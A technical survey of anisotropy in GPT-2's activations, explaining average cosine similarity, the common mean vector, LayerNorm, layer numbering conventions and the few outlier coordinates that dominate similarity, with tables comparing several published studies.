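# Anisotropy of activations across the layers and components of GPT-2 models

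## What anisotropy is and how it is measured in GPT-2

Anisotropy is an uneven spread of vectors over directions. In research on language models, these vectors are activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each word or word piece when predicting the next one. If activations pointed equally in all directions, two random ones would on average be at right angles. In GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, the activations of unrelated words often point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports this pattern in almost every layer of GPT-2 and of two other language models, BERT and ELMo, and it was extreme in GPT-2's last layer.

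Anisotropy matters because researchers use the angle between two activations to measure their similarity, and this measure needs a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose activations in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If unrelated words have an average similarity of zero, the model represents that word almost identically across sentences. But if unrelated words average 0.99, the word's activations in different sentences are less similar than those of two random words.

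### The four models and the path of one token

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 in four sizes. All four are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of blocks with the same design. They differ in the number of blocks and in width, the number of coordinates in each activation.

| Model | Blocks | Width | Parameters |
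|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | about 1.5 billion |

In the original paper, Radford and colleagues reported lower parameter counts for the small and medium models (117 and 345 million), which OpenAI later attributed to an error. They also used the name "GPT-2" only for the largest model. Later authors use the name more loosely, and Ethayarajh uses it for the 12-block model.

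GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and it accepts up to 1,024 of them at a time. In GPT-2 small, the activation for a token such as "river" starts as the sum of two learned vectors of 768 numbers, one for the token and one for its position in the input. This sum then goes through twelve blocks, each of which changes it twice.

A block begins by making a normalised copy of the vector. The operation is layer normalization, or LayerNorm: it centres and rescales the 768 numbers, then applies a learned gain and a learned bias to each coordinate. Attention combines the normalised copy for "river" with the normalised copies for the tokens before it, and produces a new vector of 768 numbers, the attention output. The block adds this output to the original vector, which LayerNorm has left untouched. It then makes a second normalised copy, this time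 of the updated vector, and passes that to the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP treats each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. The block adds this MLP output too, and the next block starts from the total. With x for the vector that enters the block:

x′ = x + Attention(LayerNorm₁(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LayerNorm₂(x′))

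(The formula leaves out the earlier tokens, which attention also uses.) After the twelfth block, the model applies one more LayerNorm and predicts the next token from the result.

The running vector that collects these additions is the residual stream. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* credits the formal version of this description to Elhage and colleagues in 2021. It is mathematically equivalent to the older description of blocks in sequence with shortcuts around them, but it shows more clearly that, before the final LayerNorm, the activation of "river" is a sum of 26 vectors: two embeddings, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs.

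### Cosine similarity and the common mean vector

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. In a space of 768 dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to right angles, and their cosines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.036. An average of 0.6 over many pairs is therefore far higher than chance would produce.

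Ethayarajh measured anisotropy in each layer as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly sampled words from different contexts. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) uses the same definition. Researchers often interpret a high average as meaning that the activations all lie in a narrow cone.

There is a simpler way to see what the average measures. Draw two tokens independently from the same collection, and let u and v be their activations after division by their own lengths, so that both have length 1. Their cosine similarity is then just u · v. Because the draws are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

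E[u · v] = E[u] · E[v] = ‖E[u]‖²

The average cosine similarity is the squared length of the mean of the unit vectors. Unit vectors spread evenly over all directions cancel, so their mean is close to zero, while any component they share remains in the mean. An average cosine of 0.64, for instance, corresponds to a mean of length 0.8. Because it is a squared length, the expected average cannot be negative.

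The identity removes the need to sample pairs. With n activations, one computes the mean of their unit vectors and squares its length. The result includes each vector's cosine with itself, which is always 1, but this raises the average by at most 1/(n − 1), or about 0.001 for a thousand activations.

The common mean vector is the average of the activations themselves, without first dividing each by its length. When all activations have about the same length L, the mean unit vector is approximately the common mean vector divided by L, so a high average cosine similarity means that the common mean vector is long compared with a typical activation. When lengths differ widely, this approximation can fail, because a very long activation strongly affects the common mean vector but counts no more than any other in the average cosine similarity.

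Because averaging is linear, the common mean vector of the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the average embeddings and the average attention and MLP outputs up to that point. Each component's contribution to that vector can therefore be measured.

### One large coordinate among 768

A single coordinate can be enough to produce a high average, as an artificial example shows. Suppose every activation has 768 coordinates. In 767 of them, the values are random with mean 0 and variance 1, independent across tokens and coordinates. The remaining coordinate is always 50.

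For two such activations, the random coordinates contribute zero to the dot product on average, since positive and negative products cancel. The constant coordinate contributes 50 × 50 = 2,500. The squared length of each activation is about 767 + 2,500 = 3,267. The average cosine similarity is therefore about

2,500 / 3,267 ≈ 0.77

which is an angle of about 40 degrees. With normally distributed coordinates nearly every pair falls within 0.03 of this value. Yet the activations have nothing in common apart from one number, and that number carries no information, because it is the same for every token.

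Centring the activations means subtracting their common mean vector from each one. Here the mean is 50 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest, so the subtraction sets the constant coordinate to 0 and leaves the random ones unchanged. The average cosine similarity drops to about zero, while the distance between any two activations stays at about 39. Centring only moves the origin from which angles are measured, so the anisotropy in this example came entirely from the activations' shared offset from the original origin.

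With a constant c in place of 50, the average is c² / (c² + 767), which reaches 0.5 when c is about 28 and 0.9 when c is about 83. Timkey and van Schijndel found a coordinate with an even larger mean, 180, in the final layer of XLNet, another language model of width 768. The other coordinates had a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Large coordinates in real models vary between tokens, however, so the average is lower than the formula gives for a constant.

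Two variations on the example mark the limits of the measure. In one, the 2,500 is spread out: each of the 768 coordinates has a mean of either +1.8 or −1.8, half of them each way, with variance 1 around it. The common mean vector is as long as before and the average cosine is again about 0.77, although no coordinate stands out. To separate the two cases, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term per coordinate,

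xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

and averaged each term over the same random pairs. The 768 averages add up to the average cosine similarity. In the original example a single coordinate supplies all of it, and in the spread-out version each supplies about 1/768.

In the other variation, the large coordinate is +50 for half the tokens and −50 for the other half. Every pair now has a cosine near +0.77 or −0.77, in equal numbers, so the average is zero. By the usual measure this collection is isotropic, though it lies mostly along one line. Centring changes nothing because the mean is already zero. Standardization does help, because it centres the activations and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over tokens, which shrinks the large coordinate to the scale of the others. Timkey and van Schijndel make the same distinction between a coordinate with a large mean, which raises the average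 cosine, and one with a large variance, which controls how cosines differ from pair to pair. For this reason, some researchers measure the unevenness that remains after centring, and their numbers are not comparable with the plain average.

### Why LayerNorm does not remove the common mean vector

Since LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, one might expect GPT-2 to centre its own activations many times over. But the two operations average over different things. For coordinate i of one token's vector x, LayerNorm computes

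gᵢ (xᵢ − m) / s + bᵢ

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that token's own 768 coordinates, and gᵢ and bᵢ are the learned gain and bias. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out.) No other token enters the calculation. Centring in the sense of the previous paragraphs works across tokens, one coordinate at a time.

In the example with the constant 50, LayerNorm first subtracts the token's own mean, about 50/768, or 0.07, and then divides by the token's standard deviation, about 2.06. The large coordinate goes from 50 to roughly 24, the spread of the others shrinks from 1 to about 0.49, and the average cosine similarity stays at 0.77. The subtraction completely removes a common mean vector only if that vector has the same value in every coordinate, which limits it to one direction in the 768-dimensional space.

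The gain and the bias can then move the average either way. With no bias and a gain of 0.1 on the large coordinate and 1 on the rest, the average in the example falls from 0.77 to 0.03. With a gain of 3 on the large coordinate, it rises to 0.97. The bias is the same vector for every token, so it adds to the mean vector of the output. Measurements on the residual stream and on its normalised copy can therefore differ greatly at the same depth, even though the model has computed the same things about the text.

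### Layer numbering

Ethayarajh ran GPT-2 through Hugging Face's software library, as did Timkey and van Schijndel, and the library's conventions have shaped how researchers number the layers. On request, the library returns a list of activations, which has 13 entries for GPT-2 small. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation describes these entries as the output of the embeddings plus the output of each layer.

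That description omits a detail about the last entry. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, from version 3.1.0 of the library, a loop runs through the blocks and stores the residual stream just before each one. After the loop, the code applies the final LayerNorm, and only then does it store the last entry. Counting the blocks from 1 to 12, the layers are as follows:

- Layer 0 is the sum of the token and position embeddings.
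- Layers 1 to 11 are the residual stream after blocks 1 to 11.
- Layer 12 is the output of block 12 after the final LayerNorm.

The raw output of block 12 does not appear in the list. A change in cosine similarity between layer 11 and layer 12 can therefore come from the twelfth block, the final LayerNorm or both, and a researcher has to record the block's raw output to separate them. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* page includes a general warning that some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it. In the ICLR blog post's measurements on GPT-2, the average length of the activations rises sharply in the last block and drops after the final LayerNorm.

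Ethayarajh includes layer 0 as a baseline without context, which is right in that no attention has taken place yet. But GPT-2 has already added position embeddings, so the same word has different layer-0 activations at different places in a sentence. Layer numbering also varies between authors. The ICLR blog post counts blocks from 0, so its block 0 produces layer 1 in the list above.

### Choices that change the number

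Even for one layer of one model, the average cosine similarity depends on several choices the researcher makes, including which activation to record. The ICLR blog post distinguishes six places in each block, or 72 in GPT-2 small: the outputs of the two LayerNorms, the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after each addition. An attention output may have a small common mean vector while the residual stream it is added to has a large one, and both can be called the block's "activations".

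Averaging activations before comparing them also greatly raises the cosine. The blogger kosti, in *GPT-2's Anisotropic Antics*, passed two unrelated sentences through GPT-2, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and compared the two averages. The cosine was usually above 0.96 and reached 0.998 at the last layer. Replacing one sentence with the string "abcdef" raised the similarity further. The artificial example explains much of this. Averaging ten tokens leaves the constant coordinate at 50 but cuts the variance of the others to a tenth, so the cosine rises from 0.77 to 2,500 / 2,577, or 0.97. Cosines between whole sentences should therefore be higher than cosines between single tokens, even when the underlying activations are the same.

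Pairs can come from one text or from different texts. The identity for the average assumes independent draws, but two tokens from one text share a topic and a context. Within a single text, the average depends on that text's mean unit vector, which combines what is common to all text with what is peculiar to this one. The within-text average must therefore be at least as high as the average across texts, apart from a small correction for the text's finite length, but how much higher has to be measured. Ethayarajh concluded that in GPT-2 words from the same sentence are no more similar than random words, which suggests a small gap, though his within-sentence measure compares each word with the sentence's mean vector and not with another word.

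The samples have differed between studies. Ethayarajh used sentences from the 2012 to 2016 SemEval textual similarity tasks, ignored words that appeared in fewer than five contexts, and estimated each average from 1,000 sampled word activations. Timkey and van Schijndel used 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles and drew 500,000 random pairs. They cut the text into inputs of 128 tokens, so they did not use the last 896 of GPT-2's 1,024 positions.

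Text length affects measured anisotropy mainly through the first token (position 0), whose activation is unlike any other in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel report that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two first tokens from different inputs have an average cosine above 0.99, against 0.623 for tokens at other positions. First tokens make up a larger share of the sample when texts are shorter, so two studies of the same layer can disagree because of text length alone. With texts of ten tokens, 19 percent of random pairs across texts include at least one first token; with 128 tokens the share is 1.6 percent, and with 1,024 it is 0.2 percent.

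First-position tokens distort centring even more than they distort the cosine. The ICLR blog post shows that their activations in the middle layers are far longer than those of other tokens, and length affects the common mean vector but not the cosine. If the first of 128 tokens had an activation fifty times as long as the others, it would add a vector of about 0.4 times the typical length to the mean. Subtracting that mean would shift the other 127 activations away from the first one's direction, which they may not share. The same effect probably contributes to the high similarity between kosti's averaged sentences, since each average included a first-position token.

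## Average cosine similarity from layer to layer in GPT-2 small

Ethayarajh plotted the average cosine similarity between his 1,000 randomly sampled words at each layer of GPT-2 small. It is roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbs steeply to almost 1 by layer 12. BERT and ELMo gave broadly similar curves, and Ethayarajh concluded that activations are generally more anisotropic in higher layers.

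Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel measured the same quantity on their Wikipedia sample, cut into 128-token inputs, and published a value for every layer. The last column below gives the angle whose cosine equals each average.

| Layer | Average cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 61° |
| 1 | 0.626 | 51° |
| 2 | 0.612 | 52° |
| 3 | 0.589 | 54° |
| 4 | 0.549 | 57° |
| 5 | 0.517 | 59° |
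| 6 | 0.485 | 61° |
| 7 | 0.466 | 62° |
| 8 | 0.461 | 63° |
| 9 | 0.466 | 62° |
| 10 | 0.498 | 60° |
| 11 | 0.640 | 50° |
| 12 | 0.885 | 28° |

Both curves turn upward at around layer 8 and end high. Before that, Ethayarajh's is roughly level, while the later one falls by about a quarter between layer 1 and layer 8. More than nine tenths of the later curve's increase after layer 8 comes in the last two layer-to-layer steps.

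In Timkey and van Schijndel's table, the average for GPT-2 rises in the first block, declines through most of the middle layers, and rises again in the last few. Layers 7, 8 and 9 are slightly below layer 0, where no attention has yet taken place. Ethayarajh, by contrast, found that nearly all the later layers in the three models were more anisotropic than the input layer, and so suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it.

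Results from two other studies, shown as plots, partly agree with these. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, sampled 1,000 words from texts that annotators had labelled with word senses. They describe average cosine similarity as rising steadily with depth in BERT and XLNet, but do not say this of GPT-2. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports a clearly non-zero average in the residual stream at all layers of GPT-2, with an increase in the final few.

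Activations can have a lower average cosine similarity, as in the middle layers, and still vary mostly along a few directions. Bihani and Rayz also computed the principal components of GPT-2's activations, the directions along which they vary most. The top ten of 768 accounted for up to 97 percent of the variance, most of it in the first component alone. This concentration was strongest in layers 3 to 8, which are largely the layers where Timkey and van Schijndel's average falls. The two results are compatible because variance depends on distances from the mean, so a few very long activations, probably those of first-position tokens, can account for most of the variance while barely affecting the average cosine.

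### Possible reasons for the gap in the middle layers

At layer 8 the two curves differ by about 0.14. The experiments differed in text, text length, choice of words and software version, and neither paper varies one while holding the others fixed. Any explanation of the gap is therefore conjecture, but simple calculations narrow the possible causes.

Chance is an unlikely cause, even though Ethayarajh's sample was small. If a word's average cosine with all the others has a standard deviation of 0.2 across words, the standard error of the overall average for 1,000 words is about 2 × 0.2 / √1000, or 0.013.

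The share of first-position tokens is a more natural suspect, because Ethayarajh's texts were short. The two sentences he quotes as examples have eight and ten words. If a share p of the sampled tokens comes from position 0, the average over all pairs is

(1 − p)² a + 2p(1 − p) b + p² c

where a is the average cosine between two ordinary tokens, b is the average between an ordinary token and a first-position token, and c is the average between two first-position tokens, which is close to 1. For Timkey and van Schijndel, p is 1/128. For texts of ten tokens it is 1/10.

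A larger share of first-position tokens can raise or lower the average, depending on b. If b is 1, the most favourable case, the measured 0.461 at layer 8 implies that a is 0.45, and ten-token texts would give an average of 0.56, still short of 0.6. If b is 0, the average for ten-token texts falls to 0.39. A larger share of first-position tokens therefore cannot close the gap by itself, and may widen it.

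Short texts could also raise the average because their tokens all sit at early positions and so receive similar position embeddings, or because those tokens have little preceding context to make their activations differ. The first explanation is plausible because Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates with the most influence on cosine similarity correlate strongly with position. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

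The choice of words may also affect the average. Ethayarajh left out rare words, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel counted every token, including punctuation and pieces of words, and found that full stops often have unusual values in the most influential coordinates. Bihani and Rayz came closest to testing this effect. They obtained consistent results from randomly sampled words and from all the words in their data with more than one sense. But both sets of words came from the same texts, so the comparison provides little evidence about punctuation or word pieces.

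Timkey and van Schijndel also report an average of 0.623 for tokens outside position 0 in layers 2 to 11, but the values for those layers in their table average 0.528. Excluding the first-position tokens cannot explain the difference, because it would raise the average only to about 0.55 even if those tokens pointed in exactly the opposite direction to all the others. The 0.623 may come from the separate sample of 10,000 tokens that they used to plot individual coordinates, but they do not state its source. The level of the curve in the middle layers is therefore uncertain by about 0.1. Its downward slope is more certain, since all 13 values in the table come from one experiment.

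### The common mean vector as a check

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied how the average activation of each token type changes with depth, which allows a check by another method. A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, so all occurrences of "river" belong to one type. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the occurrences of each of the 1,000 most frequent types in OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They then computed the mean of these 1,000 averages, called the centroid, and their average distance from it.

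These two figures lead to a rough estimate of the average cosine similarity. The calculation in the earlier example, with one constant coordinate of 50, works for any common mean vector μ. The expected dot product of two activations is ‖μ‖², and their average squared length is ‖μ‖² plus the average squared deviation from μ. If the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine is then about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + average squared deviation) = 1 / (1 + r²)

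where r is the typical deviation divided by the length of μ. Applied to the published ratios for GPT-2 small, the formula gives the last column below.

| Layer | Length of centroid | Mean distance from it | Ratio r | 1 / (1 + r²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 31.8 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
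| 5 | 50.5 | 40.8 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 58.9 | 48.1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 77.4 | 59.9 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

From layer 1 to layer 12, the centroid's length grows from 35 to 379. The distances around it grow more slowly, from 27 to 115, so they fall from about 0.8 of the centroid's length to 0.3. The similarity is high at the end of the network because the component shared by the averages for different types grows faster than the separation between them, even though the averages move further apart in absolute terms.

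The estimates, which come from different text and a different method, support the late rise in both curves. They also show that first-position tokens do not cause the rise, because Adler and colleagues began every input with an end-of-text marker, which kept ordinary words out of position 0.

The estimates are a much weaker guide to the level of the average. They use the mean distance in the table, but the formula calls for the root-mean-square distance, which is never smaller. More importantly, averaging over all occurrences of a type removes the variation that comes from position and context. Both simplifications make r too small and the estimate too high. Adler and colleagues found that a token's type accounts for only 40 percent of the variance among individual activations at the model's input. Dividing r² at layer 0 by 0.40 to restore the missing variation lowers the estimate from 0.44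 to about 0.24.

For the same reason, the nearly constant values of 0.60 to 0.63 from layer 1 to layer 9 do not settle the disagreement in Ethayarajh's favour, although they are close to his figure. Type accounts for less of the variance in deeper layers. Its share fell from 0.90 at the input to about 0.25 by layer 11 when Adler and colleagues weighted every coordinate equally. Activations of the same word in different contexts therefore spread out more relative to the differences between words. That spread could lower the average similarity between individual tokens, as in Timkey and van Schijndel's table, while the averages for whole types kept the same ratio. It could also help explain Ethayarajh's flatter curve, if the model varies each word less when short sentences give it less context. No one has tested this by measuring GPT-2 on short and long versions of the same text.

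### Why layer 0 is already at 0.48

At layer 0, an activation is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so any similarity between unrelated tokens must come from these two vectors. Token embeddings have a large component in common. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token, have an average cosine similarity of 0.518 with their mean. GPT-2 uses the same vectors as its token embeddings.

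This figure puts a lower limit on the average cosine similarity between tokens. If the unit vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with one fixed direction, their mean has a component of 0.518 along that direction, so its length is at least 0.518. The average cosine between random pairs is the square of that length, so it is at least 0.518², or about 0.27. This calculation counts each of the 50,257 tokens once, whereas running text contains common tokens far more often than rare ones.

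Position embeddings probably account for part of the remainder. They change gradually from one position to the next, so the first 128 are more alike than a sample from across 512 positions. In 128-token inputs, they add a partly constant vector to every activation, which raises the average cosine similarity. In longer inputs, they vary more and add to the spread instead. That could be why Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.48 when the corrected estimate for Adler and colleagues' 512-token inputs is only about 0.24. The near match between 0.48 and the uncorrected 0.44 may therefore be a coincidence. This explanation would be easy to test, because computing the layer 0 activations requires only the two embedding matrices and a sample of text.

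The similarity at layer 0 is also spread over many coordinates. In Timkey and van Schijndel's breakdown, no single coordinate contributes much more than 5 percent of it, unlike in later layers.

Average cosine similarity rises only from 0.484 at layer 0 to 0.626 at layer 1, but almost all of the mean vector at layer 1 comes from the first block rather than from the embeddings. In the table above, the centroid's length grows from 2.4 to 34.8. Since the new centroid is the old one plus the block's average output, that output must have a length of at least 32.

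### The last block and the final LayerNorm

The rise from 0.640 at layer 11 to 0.885 at layer 12 combines the effects of the twelfth block and the final LayerNorm. Adler and colleagues' figures help to separate the two effects because their layer 12 appears to be the raw output of the twelfth block. Their procedure for predicting layer 12 ends by adding the last MLP output, with no LayerNorm afterwards. The centroid's length of 379 also fits this reading, since the ICLR blog post found that activations become much shorter after the final LayerNorm.

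On that reading, the twelfth block raises the estimated similarity from 0.82 to 0.92 before the final LayerNorm has any effect. To lengthen the centroid from 166 to 379, the block's average output must have a length of at least 213, which is more than the centroid's length after the embeddings and the first eleven blocks.

The final LayerNorm's contribution is harder to determine. Setting Timkey and van Schijndel's averages equal to 1/(1 + r²) and solving for r gives ratios of 0.75 at layer 11 and 0.36 at layer 12, a reduction by a factor of 2.1. In Adler and colleagues' figures, the ratio falls by a factor of about 1.6 over the twelfth block. At face value, the block accounts for most of the change and the final LayerNorm for a further factor of 1.3. But the comparison mixes individual tokens with averages over types, and 128-token Wikipedia inputs with 512-token web text. Averaging over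 types may also remove more variation at layer 12 than at layer 11, in which case the block contributes less than this estimate and the LayerNorm more.

The amount each coordinate contributes to the similarity also changes at the same step. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three coordinates contribute about 27 percent each at layer 11, while a single coordinate contributes 76 percent at layer 12. The learned gain of the final LayerNorm or the output of the twelfth block could produce this shift. Comparing the average cosine similarity for the same tokens before and after the LayerNorm would settle which one does, but neither paper reports both values.

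The same uncertainty affects Ethayarajh's almost perfect similarity at layer 12, which is higher than 0.885. He used an earlier release of the library and does not specify in his description of the models whether layer 12 comes before or after the final LayerNorm. Short texts may also contribute to his higher value. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), Su and Collier passed the sentence "Cambridge is a beautiful city." through GPT-2 small and found cosines above 0.90 between its output tokens. GPT-2 medium gave a similar result, but the two larger models did not.

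## The few coordinates that produce most of the similarity

After layer 0, three of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates account for between 64 and 97 percent of the average cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found this by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate. A coordinate's share is its average term divided by the average cosine similarity. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13 percent.

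The identity for the average cosine also holds for each coordinate separately. If u is an activation divided by its length, then coordinate i contributes Cᵢ = (E[uᵢ])² to the average cosine between independently drawn tokens. A coordinate therefore contributes a lot only when its mean is far from zero relative to the length of the whole vector.

The table below gives the published shares of the top three coordinates at each layer. The last two columns show those shares multiplied by the layer's average cosine similarity.

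| Layer | Three largest shares (%) | Contribution of these three | Contribution of the other 765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4, 5.1, 5.1 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 32.4, 16.3, 15.0 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 31.9, 20.5, 14.9 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 29.4, 26.4, 14.5 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 29.7, 27.5, 15.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 32.4, 25.8, 15.0 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 35.1, 23.7, 14.8 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 37.4, 20.5, 14.4 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
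| 8 | 37.6, 15.6, 14.1 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 36.4, 19.0, 15.7 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 32.6, 25.7, 20.7 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 27.5, 26.9, 26.5 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 76.3, 13.1, 7.8 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

At layer 12, the similarity is 0.885, and all but the top three coordinates together contribute only about 0.025 of it, though there are 765 of them. The largest coordinate alone contributes 0.675. The square root of that is 0.82, so a typical activation lies about 35 degrees from that coordinate's axis. At layer 8, the top three contribute about 67 percent of the similarity of 0.461, and the others contribute about 0.15.

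The steep rise in similarity at the end of the network comes entirely from the top three coordinates. Between layers 8 and 12, their contribution grows by 0.55, while that of the other 765 falls by 0.13. The top three account for a little over half of the gentler decline from layer 1 to layer 8.

BERT and XLNet are more extreme than GPT-2, in which several coordinates contribute to the similarity until the last layer. A single coordinate contributes 88 percent of the average cosine similarity at layer 11 of BERT and 99.6 percent at layer 11 of XLNet. Older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, have no such dominant coordinate. The largest contribution from one coordinate is 3 percent in Word2Vec and about 10 percent in GloVe, and their average cosine similarities are only 0.130 and 0.104.

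### What remains after removing them

Deleting the top three coordinates would give a higher average cosine than the table's last column, because deletion also shortens the vectors. If the deleted coordinates hold a fraction q of the squared length, the new average is roughly the last column divided by 1 − q. The mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so q is at least as large as the deleted coordinates' contribution. A rough lower bound on the new average is therefore 0.025 / (1 − 0.86), or 0.18, at layer 12, and 0.15 / (1 − 0.31), or 0.22, at layer 8.

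Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top five coordinates and report that the average similarity was then at most 0.25 in every layer of the four transformers they tested. The lower bounds for layers 8 and 12 are compatible with that limit, but the layer 0 figures are not. No coordinate in layer 0 contributes more than 5.4 percent of the average similarity of 0.484, so the top five contribute at most about 26 percent, and deleting them must leave at least 0.36. Either the 0.25 limit does not apply to the embeddings, or the two results come from different samples.

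Removing the five coordinates also reverses one of Ethayarajh's conclusions. In the full space, occurrences of the same word in different contexts looked no more similar in GPT-2 than random tokens. After the removal, Timkey and van Schijndel found these occurrences more similar than random tokens at every layer. They also found that words in the same sentence became steadily more similar with depth.

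They conclude from these results that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates rather than a global property of the activations. The table fully supports this for the late rise in GPT-2, but the claim is too strong for the rest of the network. An average of around 0.2 is still well above chance and higher than in Word2Vec or GloVe, and at layer 0 the similarity is spread over many coordinates.

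### Large means and large variances

A coordinate's mean raises the average cosine similarity and its variance makes some pairs look more similar than others, but the two effects interact. Suppose coordinate i of the unit vectors has mean μ and variance σ². For two independent tokens, the product uᵢvᵢ then has

mean μ² and variance 2μ²σ² + σ⁴

A large mean therefore amplifies small variations. With σ = 0.1, the coordinate's contribution has a standard deviation across pairs of 0.07 when μ = 0.5 and 0.01 when μ = 0.

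Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much the top coordinates affect the ranking of pairs by cosine. They computed the cosine of every pair with all 768 coordinates and again without the top one, three or five, then squared the correlation between the two sets of cosines. The result, r², is the proportion of the variance in the original cosines that the reduced vectors can explain. A value near 1 means that the removed coordinates hardly affected the ranking. They also ran the test on Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two activations, removing the coordinates with the highest variance.

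| Layer | Cosine r², one removed | Cosine r², three removed | Distance r², one removed | Distance r², three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.888 | 0.983 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.894 | 0.797 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.921 | 0.490 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.428 | 0.986 | 0.022 |
| 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 | 0.909 | 0.333 |

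At layer 8, three coordinates contribute two thirds of the average cosine but explain only a small part of its variation. After they are removed, r² is still 0.797, so the cosine in the middle of GPT-2 is inflated but informative about the other coordinates. This changes quickly from layer 9 onwards. At layer 12, r² is 0.819 after one coordinate is removed and 0.232 after three, so a ranking of token pairs by cosine at the output mostly reflects three of the 768 coordinates.

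The coordinate that supplies 76 percent of the average at layer 12 is therefore not the main source of variation there, or at least not the only one. The test removes the three coordinates cumulatively, so it cannot fully separate their effects. If two coordinates vary together, deleting one has little effect while the other remains.

The distance results are probably a case of that. At layer 8, r² is 0.990 after one coordinate is removed and 0.007 after three are removed. First-position tokens, which have extreme values in a few coordinates, can explain the drop. Any pair that includes one such token stays very far apart until the last of those coordinates is removed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in language models with very large middle-layer activations, including GPT-2, one or two principal components are enough to explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers.

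The published r² values for removing three and five coordinates are identical to three decimals at every layer of all four transformers, in both the cosine and distance tables. For Word2Vec and GloVe they differ, as expected. One column is probably a copy of the other, but the paper does not show which, so the 0.232 at layer 12 may be for five removals instead of three. The RoBERTa and XLNet rows are also the same in the cosine table as in the distance table, although the two measures are different. GPT-2's rows differ between the tables except at layer 0, so this second duplication does not appear to affect them.

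### The same coordinates from block to block

Timkey and van Schijndel's shares do not show which GPT-2 coordinates rank highest, so the top three could differ from layer to layer. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, provides more direct evidence in an animation of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The animation has one frame per block and shows the first 64 coordinates for the first 64 tokens of one text. Two coordinates stand out, one positive and one negative, and they are the same across tokens and blocks. The animation covers only a twelfth of the coordinates, so it cannot show how many others behave this way.

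Timkey and van Schijndel plot the highest-variance coordinate at each layer, and the same coordinate tends to keep its unusual distribution of values across layers. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the coordinates that drive anisotropy as specific to each model and layer. These descriptions can both be true if a coordinate remains an outlier while its rank and its share of the similarity change.

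These coordinates persist across layers partly because a large value stays in the residual stream until a later output cancels it. The largest contribution corresponds to a mean of 0.45 in the unit vectors at layer 1 and 0.42 at layer 8, while Adler and colleagues' figures imply that a typical activation roughly doubles in length between those layers. If the same coordinate contributes most at both layers, its mean in the original activations must have grown by about 80 percent, so later blocks keep adding to it.

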